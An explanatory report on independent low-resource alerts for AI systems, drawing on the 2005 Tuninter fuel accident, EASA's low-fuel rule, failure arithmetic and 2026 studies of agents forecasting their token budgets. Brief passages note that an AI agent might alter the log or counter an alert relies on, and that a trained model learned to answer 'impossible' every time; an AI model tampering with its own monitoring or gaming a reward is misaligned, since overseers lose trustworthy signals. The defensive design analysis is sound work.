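# Independent hardware-level alerts for AI systems running low on resources or autonomy

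## What a low-resource alert measures and when it is independent

A low-resource alert, such as a car's fuel light or a phone's low-battery symbol, warns that a machine will soon run short of something it needs to keep working. Some AI systems run unattended for long periods on batteries, shared servers or fixed budgets, and they also run short. An alert about such a system is independent when its sensor, logic, power supply and transmission route do not depend on the system it monitors. An alert can be independent in only some of these respects.

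*Energy Constrained Hierarchical Underwater Monitoring via Local Multi-Agent RAG* (2026) describes a battery-powered station whose power is managed by an onboard software agent working with a local language model. The agent compares the energy left in the battery, in watt-hours (Wh), with the hours left in the mission, then adjusts the camera's frame rate, the interval between computing cycles and how long the model stays loaded in memory. Suppose this agent is also the researchers' only source of information about the battery. If its estimate is wrong, they receive the wrong estimate. If the computer it runs on hangs, they receive nothing and cannot tell from shore whether the station has died or has nothing to report.

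### What can run low

The most obvious resource for an alert to measure is electrical power. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) lists battery depletion in mobile and edge devices (computers that work on site, away from a data centre) alongside unstable voltage, surges and overheating power components. Cooling can run short even when electricity is plentiful, and a chip that cannot shed its heat has to slow down or stop. Processor time and memory can run short on machines that many programs share. Language models can also run out of context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, or use up their allowance of tokens, the word fragments in which providers count and bill usage. The money to pay for those tokens can also run out. No physical sensor can measure a token budget, but the provider's billing system counts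 tokens outside the agent, so an independent reading is still possible.

A system can also run low on operating autonomy, which can mean either endurance or scope for unaided action. Endurance is how long the system can run on its remaining reserves. Scope for unaided action is the range of situations it can handle without human help. For example, a delivery robot with a full battery has plenty of endurance, but it lacks scope for unaided action if it needs human help to get past a blocked pavement.

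Endurance is easy to estimate by dividing the reserve by the rate of use. Scope has no comparable measure, and the nearest substitute is the system's own confidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on calibration, meaning that an agent that reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. This tests how accurate the self-report is but does not make it independent. An outside observer can count requests for help or minutes without progress, but those signs tend to appear after the system has reached its limit. An independent alert is therefore much easier to build for endurance than for scope.

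### From sensor to response

Every alert involves a chain of steps. A sensor takes a reading, and if the reading crosses a threshold, decision logic determines whether that warrants an alert. The alert then travels along a route to a recipient, and a response follows.

The track-mounted robot in *AGRICAM* (2026), which monitors crop pollination, contains the whole chain. A sensor continuously reads the voltage of a 12-volt, 12-amp-hour battery, and software converts the voltage to a percentage by drawing a straight line between the voltages chosen for empty and full. When the percentage falls below a preset threshold, the robot drives back to its base station and powers down. The recipient is the robot itself, and no person takes part. However, the battery is lithium iron phosphate, and its voltage stays nearly flat through most of a discharge, so a small error in voltage can cause a large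 error in the charge percentage.

Decision logic matters because a raw threshold is a poor test of whether something is wrong. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), a monitoring system for computing clusters, uses several stages of decision logic. On one processor node with no job assigned, an injected fault added 130 watts for 240 minutes, and the system raised a critical alert covering the same period. On another node, a job pushed power from 690 watts to bursts near 915 watts. The first stage reacted, but a second classified the workload as routine and a third detected no violation of the expected physics, so the system raised no alert. Each added stage reduces false alarms but can also block a true one.

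A reading that hovers at the threshold would repeatedly raise and clear an alert. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which uses one level for raising the alert and another for clearing it. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across clusters of machines. Its documentation page *Node-pressure Eviction* gives an example in which the system starts freeing disk space when less than 1 GiB remains and continues until 1.5 GiB is available. A delay can serve the same purpose. By default, the monitoring program on each machine waits five minutes before changing the machine's reported state from "under pressure" to normal or back.

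That program polls, meaning it checks at intervals, by default every ten seconds. With an interrupt, the hardware or the operating system's core (the kernel) signals a change as it happens. According to Kubernetes, a steep rise in memory use between two polls can go undetected until the kernel starts killing processes. Kubernetes offers an optional kernel notification to catch such rises.

The gap is serious for AI agents. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled the memory of coding agents once a second over 144 task runs. The agent program itself used about 185 MB when idle. When it launched a test suite or an installation, memory use could change by as much as 2.9 GB within one second, and the bursts lasted a second or two. Polling every ten seconds can miss such a burst entirely. If the kernel then kills the agent, it loses minutes of accumulated context and may take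 quite a different path through the task after a restart.

Polling and interrupts work only if something still functions well enough to report. A watchdog timer can detect a failure without a report. It counts down by itself, and the monitored computer restarts it at regular intervals. If the computer fails to restart it in time, the timer triggers a reboot or a switch to a safe state. With a heartbeat, one machine similarly sends a periodic signal to others, which treat its absence as a failure. Spacecraft use a similar timer to detect lost contact with Earth. Each command from Earth restarts the timer, and if it expires, the spacecraft tries to restore contact.

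In all of these, silence triggers the alarm, but none of them measures a resource. A robot at 2% charge restarts its watchdog as regularly as one at 90%, so the alarm comes only once the battery is flat. The lead time, the interval between alert and exhaustion, is then zero. Silence-based alarms are more useful for guarding the alert itself. If a battery monitor sends an all-clear every minute and the recipient treats a missing message as a low battery, a failed monitor or broken link causes an unnecessary warning rather than a missed one.

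### Level and sufficiency

A meter measures the resource level, or how much is left. Determining sufficiency, or whether that amount is enough to finish the task, also requires a forecast of how much the task will use.

*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), a framework for checking an AI system's decisions on small satellites, gives an example in which a satellite with its battery at 31% will enter the Earth's shadow in three minutes. The AI system proposes to run a wildfire model that would add 0.52 watts to a load of 3.70 watts. The solar panels supply 4.20 watts, so the balance would be −0.02 watts against a required margin of +0.5. The framework flags the request but does not block it, because its severity score of 0.62 is below the blocking level. The battery percentage alone could not show whether the satellite had enough power to run the model. Even the power balance is only partly a forecast,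 because it includes solar power that the satellite is about to lose. A full test would compare the energy in the battery with the energy the satellite would use during the whole dark part of its orbit.

Resource use is even harder to forecast for language-model agents because it varies from run to run. Zheng and colleagues ran one programming task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with different code changes each time. The number of conversation rounds had almost no correlation with peak memory.

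Rabanser and colleagues turn this kind of spread into a score. For each resource, such as cost, time or calls to outside services, they divide the standard deviation across repeated runs by the mean. They then average those ratios and take the exponential of the negative of that average. An agent that uses exactly the same amount every time scores 1, and an agent whose standard deviation is half its mean scores about 0.61. A forecast needs a wider margin when the score is lower. Having the agent make the forecast does not easily solve this, because language-model agents often raise the alarm late when predicting their own shortfall.

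### Where to set the threshold

An alert helps only if enough remains, when it sounds, for someone or something to respond. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance on industrial plant from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, names the ingredients of a sound setting: accurate instruments, speed of response and adequate margins. For a resource that drains away they combine into a simple sum:

threshold = highest consumption rate × (detection delay + response time) + measurement error + reserve

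The rate has to be the highest that the system may reach before the response is complete, because an alert based on the average rate could come too late when the system uses more than average. In an invented example, a robot draws at most 30 watts, its monitor needs up to 5 minutes to detect the low level, and the robot needs 20 minutes to return to its charger. It could use 12.5 Wh in those 25 minutes. With another 3 Wh for error in the gauge and 5 Wh in reserve, the alert has to sound at 20.5 Wh.

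The 20.5 Wh threshold is about 14% of a full charge on a battery with the pollination robot's nominal capacity of 144 Wh. If a person has to notice the warning first and takes an hour to do so, the threshold rises by 30 Wh to 50.5 Wh, about 35% of a full charge, and the robot has 30 Wh less to use for work. In either case, the threshold guarantees that the robot can return safely, but not that it can finish its job.

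The same calculation shows why a fixed threshold works badly for agents' memory. If memory use rises by 2.9 GB per second and the delay is ten seconds, the threshold needs a margin of 29 GB. Real bursts end long before they reach 29 GB, but the largest that Zheng and colleagues recorded peaked at 4,060 MB in a task that averaged 264 MB. They calculate that a limit set at the peak wastes over 90% of the allocated memory, while a limit near the average gets agents killed.

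Zheng and colleagues' remedy moves enforcement into the kernel, where a controller slows a process that uses too much memory instead of killing it, and sends the agent a plain-language message when a tool call fails for lack of memory. In a replay of recorded memory traces, all three agent sessions survived a shortage that killed one of them without the controller. *TenonAgent* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports much worse results for it: a high threshold let memory spikes overlap until the machine crashed, and a low one, such as 400 MB, throttled legitimate work until it nearly stalled. These results deserve some caution because they come from a competitor, but Zheng and colleagues' own measurements would lead one to expect the same dilemma with any fixed limit.

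### Independence, link by link

HSE defines independence as the ability of a protective system to act alone, without depending on or being influenced by other protective measures, control systems or common utilities. In a low-resource alert, each link must meet this definition separately.

A sensor is independent if it takes its own reading instead of reusing the figure the monitored system already relies on. Logic is independent if it runs on a processor that keeps working when the monitored one hangs. The monitoring program in Kubernetes doesn't meet this condition because it runs on the machine whose memory it measures. Power is independent if the alert can keep working after the battery it reports on runs out or fails. The pollination robot has a single battery for its motor and its computer, so a sudden battery failure would also disable the warning. A route is independent if the message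 can be sent without relying on the monitored system or its network connection.

Computer engineers call monitoring data in-band if they pass through the monitored computer's own operating system, and out-of-band if they travel by a separate processor and connection. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) surveys both kinds of power measurement. In-band tools are cheap and readily available, but a common one for Nvidia's processors samples only about a quarter of the actual running time under heavy load and so underestimates the energy a job uses. Reading a processor's power registers more than 100 times a second also interrupts the workload being measured. Separate hardware probes avoid that interference and catch brief spikes that the in-band counters miss. Public cloud customers can seldom use either kind, because providers restrict access to hardware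 readings for fear that outsiders could infer secrets from them.

Separate parts can still fail together. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as a common-cause failure only if it meets four criteria. First, two or more components must fail or be degraded or defective. Second, this must happen close enough in time to put the safety function in doubt. Third, the failures must come from a single shared cause and a mechanism that couples the components. Fourth, they must lie within the defined boundary of the component.

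The most important failure to guard against in an alert is a single fault that disables both the system and its warning. When a Tuninter airliner ran out of fuel in 2005, the low-fuel warning stayed silent because it relied on the same wrong gauge as the crew. Low-resource alerts are especially exposed to this kind of failure because they often run on the same resource they monitor. HSE asks designers to define how far an alarm system can survive common causes of failure, such as a loss of power.

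An alert can fail because the person receiving it does not act correctly, even when the equipment works. A human-mediated channel is one in which a person must notice, relay or approve something before anything happens. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, and allows one in a hundred at best, with exceptional care over training and alarm design. If an alarm fails once in a thousand demands but relies on a typical operator, the combination still fails about once in ten. An automatic response removes that limit, but it does not protect against a monitored system that can alter the readings. Altered readings defeat the alert even when everything else works.

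A search of research preprints found no complete design of this kind for an AI system, but it did not cover commercial products or news reports. Several designs come close. *INSIGHT-HPC* raises automatic alerts from cluster measurements, but the fault it was shown detecting was excess power draw, not a shortage. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes a signed licence that gives a chip a budget of computation, in a unit the hardware can count, such as operations, tokens or running time. The device halts when the budget runs out, but does not necessarily warn anyone beforehand. *Machines that know they are aging* (2026) describes a system that judges for itself when to switch to lighter models and shorter plans as its hardware degrades.

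The evidence therefore has to come from systems in aviation, robotics, data centres and AI research that do part of the job. To compare them, we can ask what the sensor measures, what route the alert takes, who or what acts on it, and what the monitored system can change.

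## Aircraft fuel warnings: the Tuninter accident and the European rule that followed

On 6 August 2005 an ATR 72 turboprop flown by the Tunisian airline Tuninter ran out of fuel over the Mediterranean, and both engines stopped. The crew ditched off Sicily, and 16 of the 39 people on board died. The cockpit had a fuel gauge and a low-fuel light for each wing tank, but the lights took their data from the gauge, which read at least 1,800 kg too high. Italian investigators called for a warning that did not depend on the gauge. In 2012 the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted a rule that comes close to requiring one.

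### How the gauge silenced the warning

The accident began with a repair the day before. *False Positive* (Lacagnina, 2009) reconstructs it from the final report of Italy's air safety investigators, the ANSV. Probes in the wing tanks measure electrical capacitance, and the cockpit gauge converts their signals into kilograms. The conversion depends on the shape and size of the tanks and on the number of probes, so the ATR 72 and the smaller ATR 42 need different gauges. But technicians install both gauges in the same way, and the two look identical except for the maximum printed for each tank, which is 2,500 kg for the ATR 72 and 2,250 kg for the ATR 42.

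On 5 August the captain reported that the gauge's display was hard to read, and he logged 790 kg of fuel remaining. A technician looked up the correct part numbers in the manufacturer's catalogue but could not find them in the airline's stock database, where someone had entered them without dashes. A broader search led him to an ATR 42 gauge, because the database wrongly listed a part of that type as suitable for both the ATR 42 and the ATR 72. A colleague on the next shift installed it without checking the catalogue. The job card required him only to check that the display lit up properly, not to measure the fuel with the sticks built into the underside of the wing.

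The new gauge read 3,100 kg with 790 kg in the tanks. From then on, the crew worked with the middle column of this table:

| Moment | Gauge (kg) | Actual fuel (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| After the gauge was replaced | 3,100 | 790 |
| After refuelling in Tunis | 3,800 | 1,255 |
| On landing at Bari | 2,300 | 305 |
| After refuelling at Bari | 2,700 | 570 |
| When the engines stopped | 1,800 | 0 |

There were several chances to catch the error. The captain noticed that no refuelling slip explained the rise from 790 to 3,100 kg. The dispatcher told him that another crew had probably kept the slip and promised to find it, but there was no slip because nobody had added any fuel. In Tunis, 465 kg of new fuel raised the reading by 700 kg, and at Bari 265 kg raised it by 400 kg. On the flight between them, the reading fell by 1,500 kg while the engines burned about 950 kg. *Fuel Quantity Indication System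 and Fuel Policy*, guidance from the manufacturer ATR, tells pilots to compare the gauge with the tanker receipt and the fuel used. Either comparison would have exposed the error, but both depended on a person making them.

The low-fuel lights were supposed to work without any such comparison. ANSV's safety recommendation of December 2005, *Raccomandazione di sicurezza*, explains why they did not. Each light should come on, with a chime, when its tank holds less than 160 kg, but the gauge that calculated the fuel quantity also switched on the light. Tests showed that an ATR 42 gauge connected to empty ATR 72 tanks reads 900 kg for each tank. The reading could therefore never fall to 160 kg, so the warning could never come on. Checking that the lamps and the chime worked would not have revealed the problem.

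A warning with its own sensor and logic, set at the same level, would have come on before the aircraft landed at Bari, since it arrived with less than 320 kg in its two tanks, and again during the final flight. The 570 kg on board at departure lasted about 48 minutes, so at that average rate the last 320 kg would have given the crew roughly 27 minutes of warning with both engines running, instead of none.

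The false reading also misled the crew after the fuel ran out. The right engine stopped at about 23,000 feet and the left one about 100 seconds later. Because the gauge still showed 1,800 kg, the pilots looked for an engine fault and kept trying to restart until the aircraft was close to 4,000 feet. They did not turn the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow, which would have reduced drag and lengthened the glide. ANSV later had two experienced crews fly the same glide in a simulator. One reached the runway at Palermo, and the other came down about a nautical mile short. According to Lacagnina, the investigators cautioned that holding the right speed amid the distractions of a real emergency would have been very difficult.

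A remedy had existed since 2002, when ATR published an additional low-level detection system for one version of the ATR 72, intended for flights on routes far from a diversion airport. According to ATR, on aircraft with a second trigger, the alert comes on if the gauge reads below 160 kg or if the feeder tank, the compartment that supplies the engine, is not full. Because either condition is enough, a gauge that reads too high cannot block the alert.

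### When the crew distrusts the gauge

Almost exactly two years before the Tuninter accident, an engine stopped on an ATR 42 of the Irish airline Aer Arann flying from London Luton to Galway. The right wing tank was almost empty. Flight International attributes this to a refuelling error, while EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 2011-13* (2011) attributes it to the captain, who while on the ground had accidentally transferred fuel to the left tank. The crew thought the fuel gauge was faulty. They diverted and landed safely on the other engine.

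The Tuninter crew trusted a fuel gauge that was wrong, whereas the Aer Arann crew distrusted one that seems to have been right. A warning driven by the gauge is of little use in either situation, because it stays silent when the gauge reads high and gives no new evidence to pilots who already suspect the gauge. A second sensor could settle the matter if the pilots know it is separate. The Irish investigators recommended in 2005 that EASA consider requiring warning systems to be independent of the main gauging system.

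British investigators made a similar recommendation after a failure on a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 in February 2005. A computer stopped moving fuel automatically between tanks. One engine stopped and another began to lose power, although the aircraft still carried enough fuel. According to Flight International, the system's logic kept the low-fuel warnings from reaching the crew. A gauge showing the total fuel on board would not have revealed the problem, because the engines depended on the fuel in the tanks that fed them.

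### What the European rule requires

EASA accepted the Italian recommendation in 2006 and, from September 2008, applied a special condition on low-fuel warnings to new aircraft designs. It proposed a permanent rule in 2011. Its working group had found 30 accidents and 35 incidents since 1970 involving low fuel, exhausted fuel or the faults that lead to them. The accidents killed 322 people. EASA judged that the new standard would have helped in 24 of the accidents and 25 of the incidents.

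Those figures are EASA's judgement of past events, and the aircraft manufacturer Cessna disputed them. Cessna pointed out that many of the crews had broken operating rules, deliberately or not, and that another alert might not have changed what they did. EASA conceded in its *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2011-13* (2012) that violations were common, but argued that a well-designed alert can still catch the attention of a busy crew. The Tuninter accident is among the stronger cases for the rule because the pilots did not know they were short of fuel.

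EASA added the rule to CS-25, its design standard for large aeroplanes, through a decision and the accompanying *CS-25 Amendment 12 Explanatory Note* (2012). Paragraph 25.1305(a)(2) requires a continuous display of the total usable fuel and a means of showing the quantity in each tank. It also requires alerts for any condition that would starve an engine of fuel if not corrected, including leaks, abnormal transfers between tanks and trapped fuel, which the gauge counts but the engines cannot use.

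The low-level alert applies to any tank that should not run empty in flight. It must reach the crew when the usable fuel in that tank falls to the amount needed to run the engine or engines for 30 minutes at cruise. No single failure may adversely affect both the alert and the quantity indication for that tank.

The ATR's old threshold would have provided close to 30 minutes on the Tuninter flight, so the second condition is the one that would have mattered. Under EASA's accompanying guidance on this condition, manufacturers have to analyse at least two failures: a gauging system that reads too high and one that gives no reading. No single failure of the gauging system, including a total loss of its power supply, may prevent the alert from triggering correctly.

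This is weaker than a requirement for separate sensors. The Canadian manufacturer Bombardier asked EASA to confirm that the gauge and the alert could share level sensors, arguing that each tank has several and the alert would still work if one failed. EASA did not answer directly, but replied that it had added the word "single" to clarify the text, and elsewhere that the rule "does not impose a specific system architecture". A design with several shared sensors could therefore comply if the manufacturer showed that no single failure would corrupt both the gauge and the alert. The Tuninter arrangement could not comply, because one instrument both calculated the quantity and triggered the warning.

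The added word also narrowed the rule. EASA's draft had ruled out "the same failure", and Cessna feared this could cover a complete loss of electrical power, which would take several separate faults at once. EASA agreed that it had not meant to include such combinations. Shared sensors leave another gap, because one maintenance mistake can affect several of them. Bombardier argued that technicians normally recalibrate both systems after replacing a sensor, which would avoid the kind of error that happened at Tuninter. But a mistake in that recalibration could make both systems inaccurate.

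### Objections to the alert

Embraer, the Brazilian manufacturer, wanted EASA to allow shared faults that made the alert sound too early. It argued that a crew must act on the alert whatever the gauge reads, so an early alert does not reduce safety. EASA refused because early alerts would be nuisance alarms, which could make the crew lose confidence in the system or prompt an unnecessary emergency landing.

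A later incident supports EASA's concern about confidence. In March 2014 an Air France Airbus A319 took off with a gauging system that overstated its fuel by 1,270 kg. A low-level alert for the left tank sounded 15 minutes after take-off, but FlightGlobal reports that the crew took it for a nuisance alarm caused by a known probe failure. The left engine failed about 45 minutes after the alert, and mechanics later found the left tank empty.

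Another commenter, Nigel Webster, argued that 30 minutes at cruise is almost irrelevant to a crew making repeated attempts to land, and that an alarm would add stress for pilots who already knew they were in trouble. EASA answered that the low-level alert is a last chance, and that alerts about leaks or trapped fuel should come earlier. It also expected the fuel to last longer than 30 minutes in most cases, because engines burn less during descent and approach. This argument is weaker for a crew that has to climb away from a failed landing and fly somewhere else.

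The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a more basic objection, that thirty minutes of fuel is not enough for an aircraft an hour from the nearest suitable airport. US rules allow some commuter and charter aircraft to fly up to three hours away. The FAA wanted an alert that sounds when the fuel falls below what the aircraft needs to reach its destination, while enough remains to divert safely. Since 2007 it had required such an alert on aircraft approved for extended operations far from an airport, except those with a flight engineer. It had accepted designs for two recent aircraft that met the requirement by combining several alerts.

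EASA's working group had rejected an automatic check of this kind by a majority. The forecasts would have to cover abnormal conditions, such as flaps stuck extended, and nobody can predict how a leak will develop. EASA estimated that the check might have added an alert in seven of the accidents and one incident, but that the other proposed alerts already offered a way to avoid all eight. It had also found no case in which a correctly triggered low-level alert came when the aircraft was too far from a place to land.

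The group also noted that a false gauge reading would make the forecast wrong. In the Tuninter case, a forecast based on the gauge's 2,700 kg reading at Bari would have shown enough fuel to reach Djerba, because the captain had chosen that figure for the journey. The FAA's alert is better for a crew with a correct gauge and a long way to go, but it needs an independent fuel measurement.

The US and European rules remained different. In Notice 87-3, the FAA had proposed a low-fuel alert much like EASA's, but it dropped the proposal because the alert would do little for aircraft more than 30 minutes from a safe landing. The corresponding US paragraph, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 25.1305* from the April 2025 code, requires a fuel quantity indicator for each tank. The FAA cited to EASA an explicit US requirement for a low-fuel alert, but that requirement covers only extended operations.

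### Aircraft already in service

EASA's rule applies to new designs and major changes to old ones, so airlines did not have to refit existing ATRs. For those aircraft, regulators instead tried to prevent the wrong gauge from being installed. After the accident ANSV urged operators to check their gauges, but in March 2006 a crew in Düsseldorf found an ATR 42 gauge in an ATR 72. They caught the error on the ground by comparing the reading with the fuel left after the previous flight. In an airworthiness directive, EASA (2013) made it mechanically impossible to install the smaller aircraft's gauge in the larger one. According to the directive, the existing fuel system complied with the requirements that applied to it.

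A mechanical block prevents that mistake, but a gauge can read high for other reasons. In September 2019 an ATR 72 in Brazil diverted to Itaituba after its destination, Manaus, closed unexpectedly. One engine ran down on the final approach and the other after landing. According to the accident summary *AT72, vicinity Itaituba, Brazil, 2019*, undetected faults in the fuel sensing system had made the gauge read high and disrupted the low-fuel indication. The warning still came on this time, but erratically. AeroInside's *MAP AT72 at Manaus and Itaituba on Sep 16th 2019* reports that the main caution light came on five times, each time because of low fuel. The crew first noticed it on the way to Itaituba, although the flight data showed it had already come on while they were circling at Manaus.

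ATR has since strengthened its advice about the second trigger. Its *In Service Feedback* "highly recommends" that operators add the trigger to certain aircraft that have only the gauge-driven alert.

### The arithmetic of shared faults

An invented example shows why shared faults matter so much. Suppose that a gauge and an alert each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on the same use once in a million:

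1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, which disable both channels together. These alone occur once in 10,000 uses. If *p* is the failure rate of each channel and *β* is the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is:

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* at 0.001 and *β* at 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is about 0.0000008. The pair is therefore about a hundred times more likely to fail than it would be if all failures were unrelated, and nearly all of the risk comes from the tenth of failures that share a cause.

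Reducing each channel's separate faults would therefore achieve almost nothing, because the second term is already tiny. Adding a third channel exposed to the same cause would not help either. Cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would reduce joint failures to about one in 91,000. On the Tuninter aircraft, the shared fraction was 100% for any fault that made the gauge read high, so the low-fuel lights added no protection against such a fault. EASA's condition on single failures targets the first term but sets no numerical limit on it.

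The calculation assumes that faults arise by accident and at a steady rate. This is reasonable for aircraft, because a fuel tank cannot alter its own reading. But an AI agent may be able to write to the log or counter that an alert relies on, and a failure rate measured in ordinary operation does not measure that risk.

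## Language-model agents asked to warn when their budget will not suffice

Unlike the Tuninter crew, whose gauge was wrong, a language-model agent working to a token budget usually has an accurate count, because the provider counts every token for billing. To give an alert, the agent must also forecast how many more tokens the task will take. In tests published in 2026, agents mostly underestimated this number, which delays a warning. They did so even though they seem well placed to forecast it, since they have the task, the tools and the record of their progress.

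### A test that let agents answer "impossible"

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four environments: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. In Sokoban, the agent solves a puzzle by pushing boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, it answers questions by running searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens. SWE-bench gives a coding agent real bug reports from the software site GitHub. Warehouse simulates a consumer-electronics business, using sales data from a real company, and limits money, weeks and storage space instead of tokens.

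The researchers first let each agent work without a budget and recorded how much each turn consumed. They then showed the same model the record up to a certain turn and asked how much more the run would need to finish within the limit. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound or answer "impossible". They asked this after every turn but the last in three of the environments, and after a sample of turns in SWE-bench. The questions came after the run, so the tokens used to answer them did not add to its usage.

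The prompt stated the limit and how much the run had used so far. The models therefore had an accurate reading of the remaining budget and only had to forecast whether it would suffice, so better metering would not have improved their answers.

For runs that did succeed, Lin and colleagues scored an interval by whether it contained the true remaining cost, *R*, and by how narrow it was:

score = 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / *R*

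The score is zero if the interval misses *R*, if it is wider than *R*, or if the model answered "impossible". If a run needs another 1,000 tokens, an estimate of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7 because it contains that number and is 300 tokens wide. An estimate of 400 to 1,500 also contains it but scores zero because it is too wide. An estimate of 600 to 950 scores zero because it misses by 50 tokens.

A score for alerts would need to penalize underestimates more than overestimates. If the agent in this example needs 1,000 tokens and has 980 left, an upper bound of 950 would suggest that it has enough, so it would give no warning. An estimate of 1,050 to 1,400 also misses by 50 tokens, but it would correctly trigger a warning.

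The answer "impossible" also doesn't always indicate a shortage, because it is correct for any run that failed or went over its limit. In Sokoban the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push into a corner can make a puzzle unsolvable however many tokens remain. Someone who receives this answer cannot tell from it whether a bigger budget would help.

### Late warnings and missing ones

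In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the intervals that missed were too low more often than too high. This held at every stage of the runs. Within each environment, weaker models were more optimistic. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 came closest to missing equally in both directions, but their misses were still more often too low.

In failed runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last 20% of the run. In Sokoban, 20% of the budget is 500 tokens and a single response could use up to 800, so a warning at that point may come too late for another full-length response.

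In about half of the failed runs, no alarm came at all. This table adds up the counts that Lin and colleagues give for the five models:

| Environment | Failed runs | Failed runs with an alarm | Tokens saved by stopping at the alarm (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 251 | 41 | 0–19% |
| Sokoban | 398 | 172 | 11–48% |
| SWE-bench | 125 | 44 | 7–51% |
| Warehouse | 320 | 293 | 42–91% |

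The number for Warehouse is high partly because of how the researchers created its failures. The simulation has no natural point at which a run succeeds, so they gave half of the recorded runs a cash target or budget that the run had not met. They drew these limits at random from a wide range, and some were plainly out of reach. Across the other three environments, the agents raised an alarm in 257 of 774 failed runs, or about a third. The true share for SWE-bench may be higher than the table shows, because the researchers did not ask after every turn.

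In Search-R1, Qwen3-235B raised 40 of the 41 alarms. Its runs averaged ten turns, while the other models finished in two to four, so they had little opportunity to warn.

Even so, the alarms have some value. Across the four environments, a program that ended each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The 64% figure is for GPT-5.2 Instant and depends heavily on Warehouse, where the model's alarms would have saved 91%, compared with 20% on the coding tasks.

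Warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms. Lin and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 13.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant in Warehouse (176 of 1,279 answers). The 128 runs of eleven turns yield only about 1,280 answers in all, so this total must include the runs that the researchers had made unreachable, in which "impossible" was correct. Among the reachable runs, the rate was probably about twice as high.

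These savings also leave out the cost of asking for an estimate. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) measured that cost by having eight models estimate their own token use before starting each of 500 SWE-bench tasks, and letting them inspect the code first. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task. Sonnet 4.5's estimates cost about a third as much as the task, and GPT-5.2's less than 6%.

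The estimates were poor for what they cost. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and all eight models underestimated their use. The two studies share three authors, so they are not fully independent, but they used different procedures and mostly different models, and both found that the models tended to be optimistic. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and the percentages may differ for the stronger ones released since.

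### Skill at the task and skill at the forecast

Lin and colleagues argue that agents' ability to do their work is largely separate from their ability to judge whether a budget will suffice, so the optimism need not disappear as agents improve. They cite a correlation of about 0.35, but they report this number for three different pairs of measures. In the introduction it relates task success to the share of intervals that contain the true cost. In the results it relates task success to the ability to tell feasible tasks from impossible ones, and later it relates that ability to the share of correct intervals. The repetition makes the number hard to rely on, although three pairs could have the same correlation by coincidence.

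Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks in both Search-R1 and coding, but it was not the best at estimating their cost. In Search-R1, it completed 75.8% of tasks, but only 23.1% of its intervals contained the true cost. Sonnet 4.6 completed 71.1%, and 36.5% of its intervals did. On the coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones, and GPT-5.2 Instant gave the most accurate intervals.

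Seeing more of the run did not reliably improve agents' judgment either. In Sokoban, Gemini's score for judging feasibility was 21.9 points higher over all turns than on the first turn alone, but on SWE-bench, Qwen3-235B's was 12.5 points lower. So an operator cannot assume that an agent's latest estimate is its best one.

Training improved a small model at judging whether a task was feasible much more easily than at estimating its cost. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and a simplified Sokoban with a single box. After fine-tuning on correct answers, the model distinguished feasible cases from impossible ones with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. The share of its intervals that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47%, but reaching 47% with reasonably narrow intervals took a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers. The midpoint of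 the interval was still typically 28% away from the true cost.

The paper's abstract presents 47% as a ceiling, but its results vary more widely. The same kind of training brought the share to 56.7% in Search-R1 and to 78.5% for money in Warehouse. On SWE-bench, the trained model produced no intervals that the researchers could score. Models trained in one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when tested in another, so an operator would probably have to retrain the forecaster for each new kind of work.

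Two of the training results show that an alarm can score well on one measure and still be useless. When the researchers trained the model to give very wide intervals, more than 90% of them contained the true cost, but their midpoints were typically off by about 170%. When they used rewards without first showing the model correct answers, it learned to answer "impossible" every time, which catches every failure but also stops every run that would have succeeded.

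### Forecasts that do not ask the agent

An independent alert needs a forecast from somewhere else. The simplest method assumes that the run will go on costing what it has cost on average so far. Lin and colleagues used it in Warehouse as a baseline for judging the models:

remaining cost = (cost so far ÷ turns so far) × total turns − cost so far

Suppose a business has spent $240,000 in 4 of 11 turns. At that average of $60,000 a turn, it would need another $420,000 for the remaining seven turns. If the budget has only $350,000 left, an alert can already sound. The calculation needs only a meter and a turn counter.

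For money, this sum was often about as accurate as the models' estimates. For storage space, the models did better in most comparisons, especially early in the run, probably because the simulated warehouse starts empty and the first few turns give little idea of how full it will become. A model can account for goods already on order, which an average of past use leaves out.

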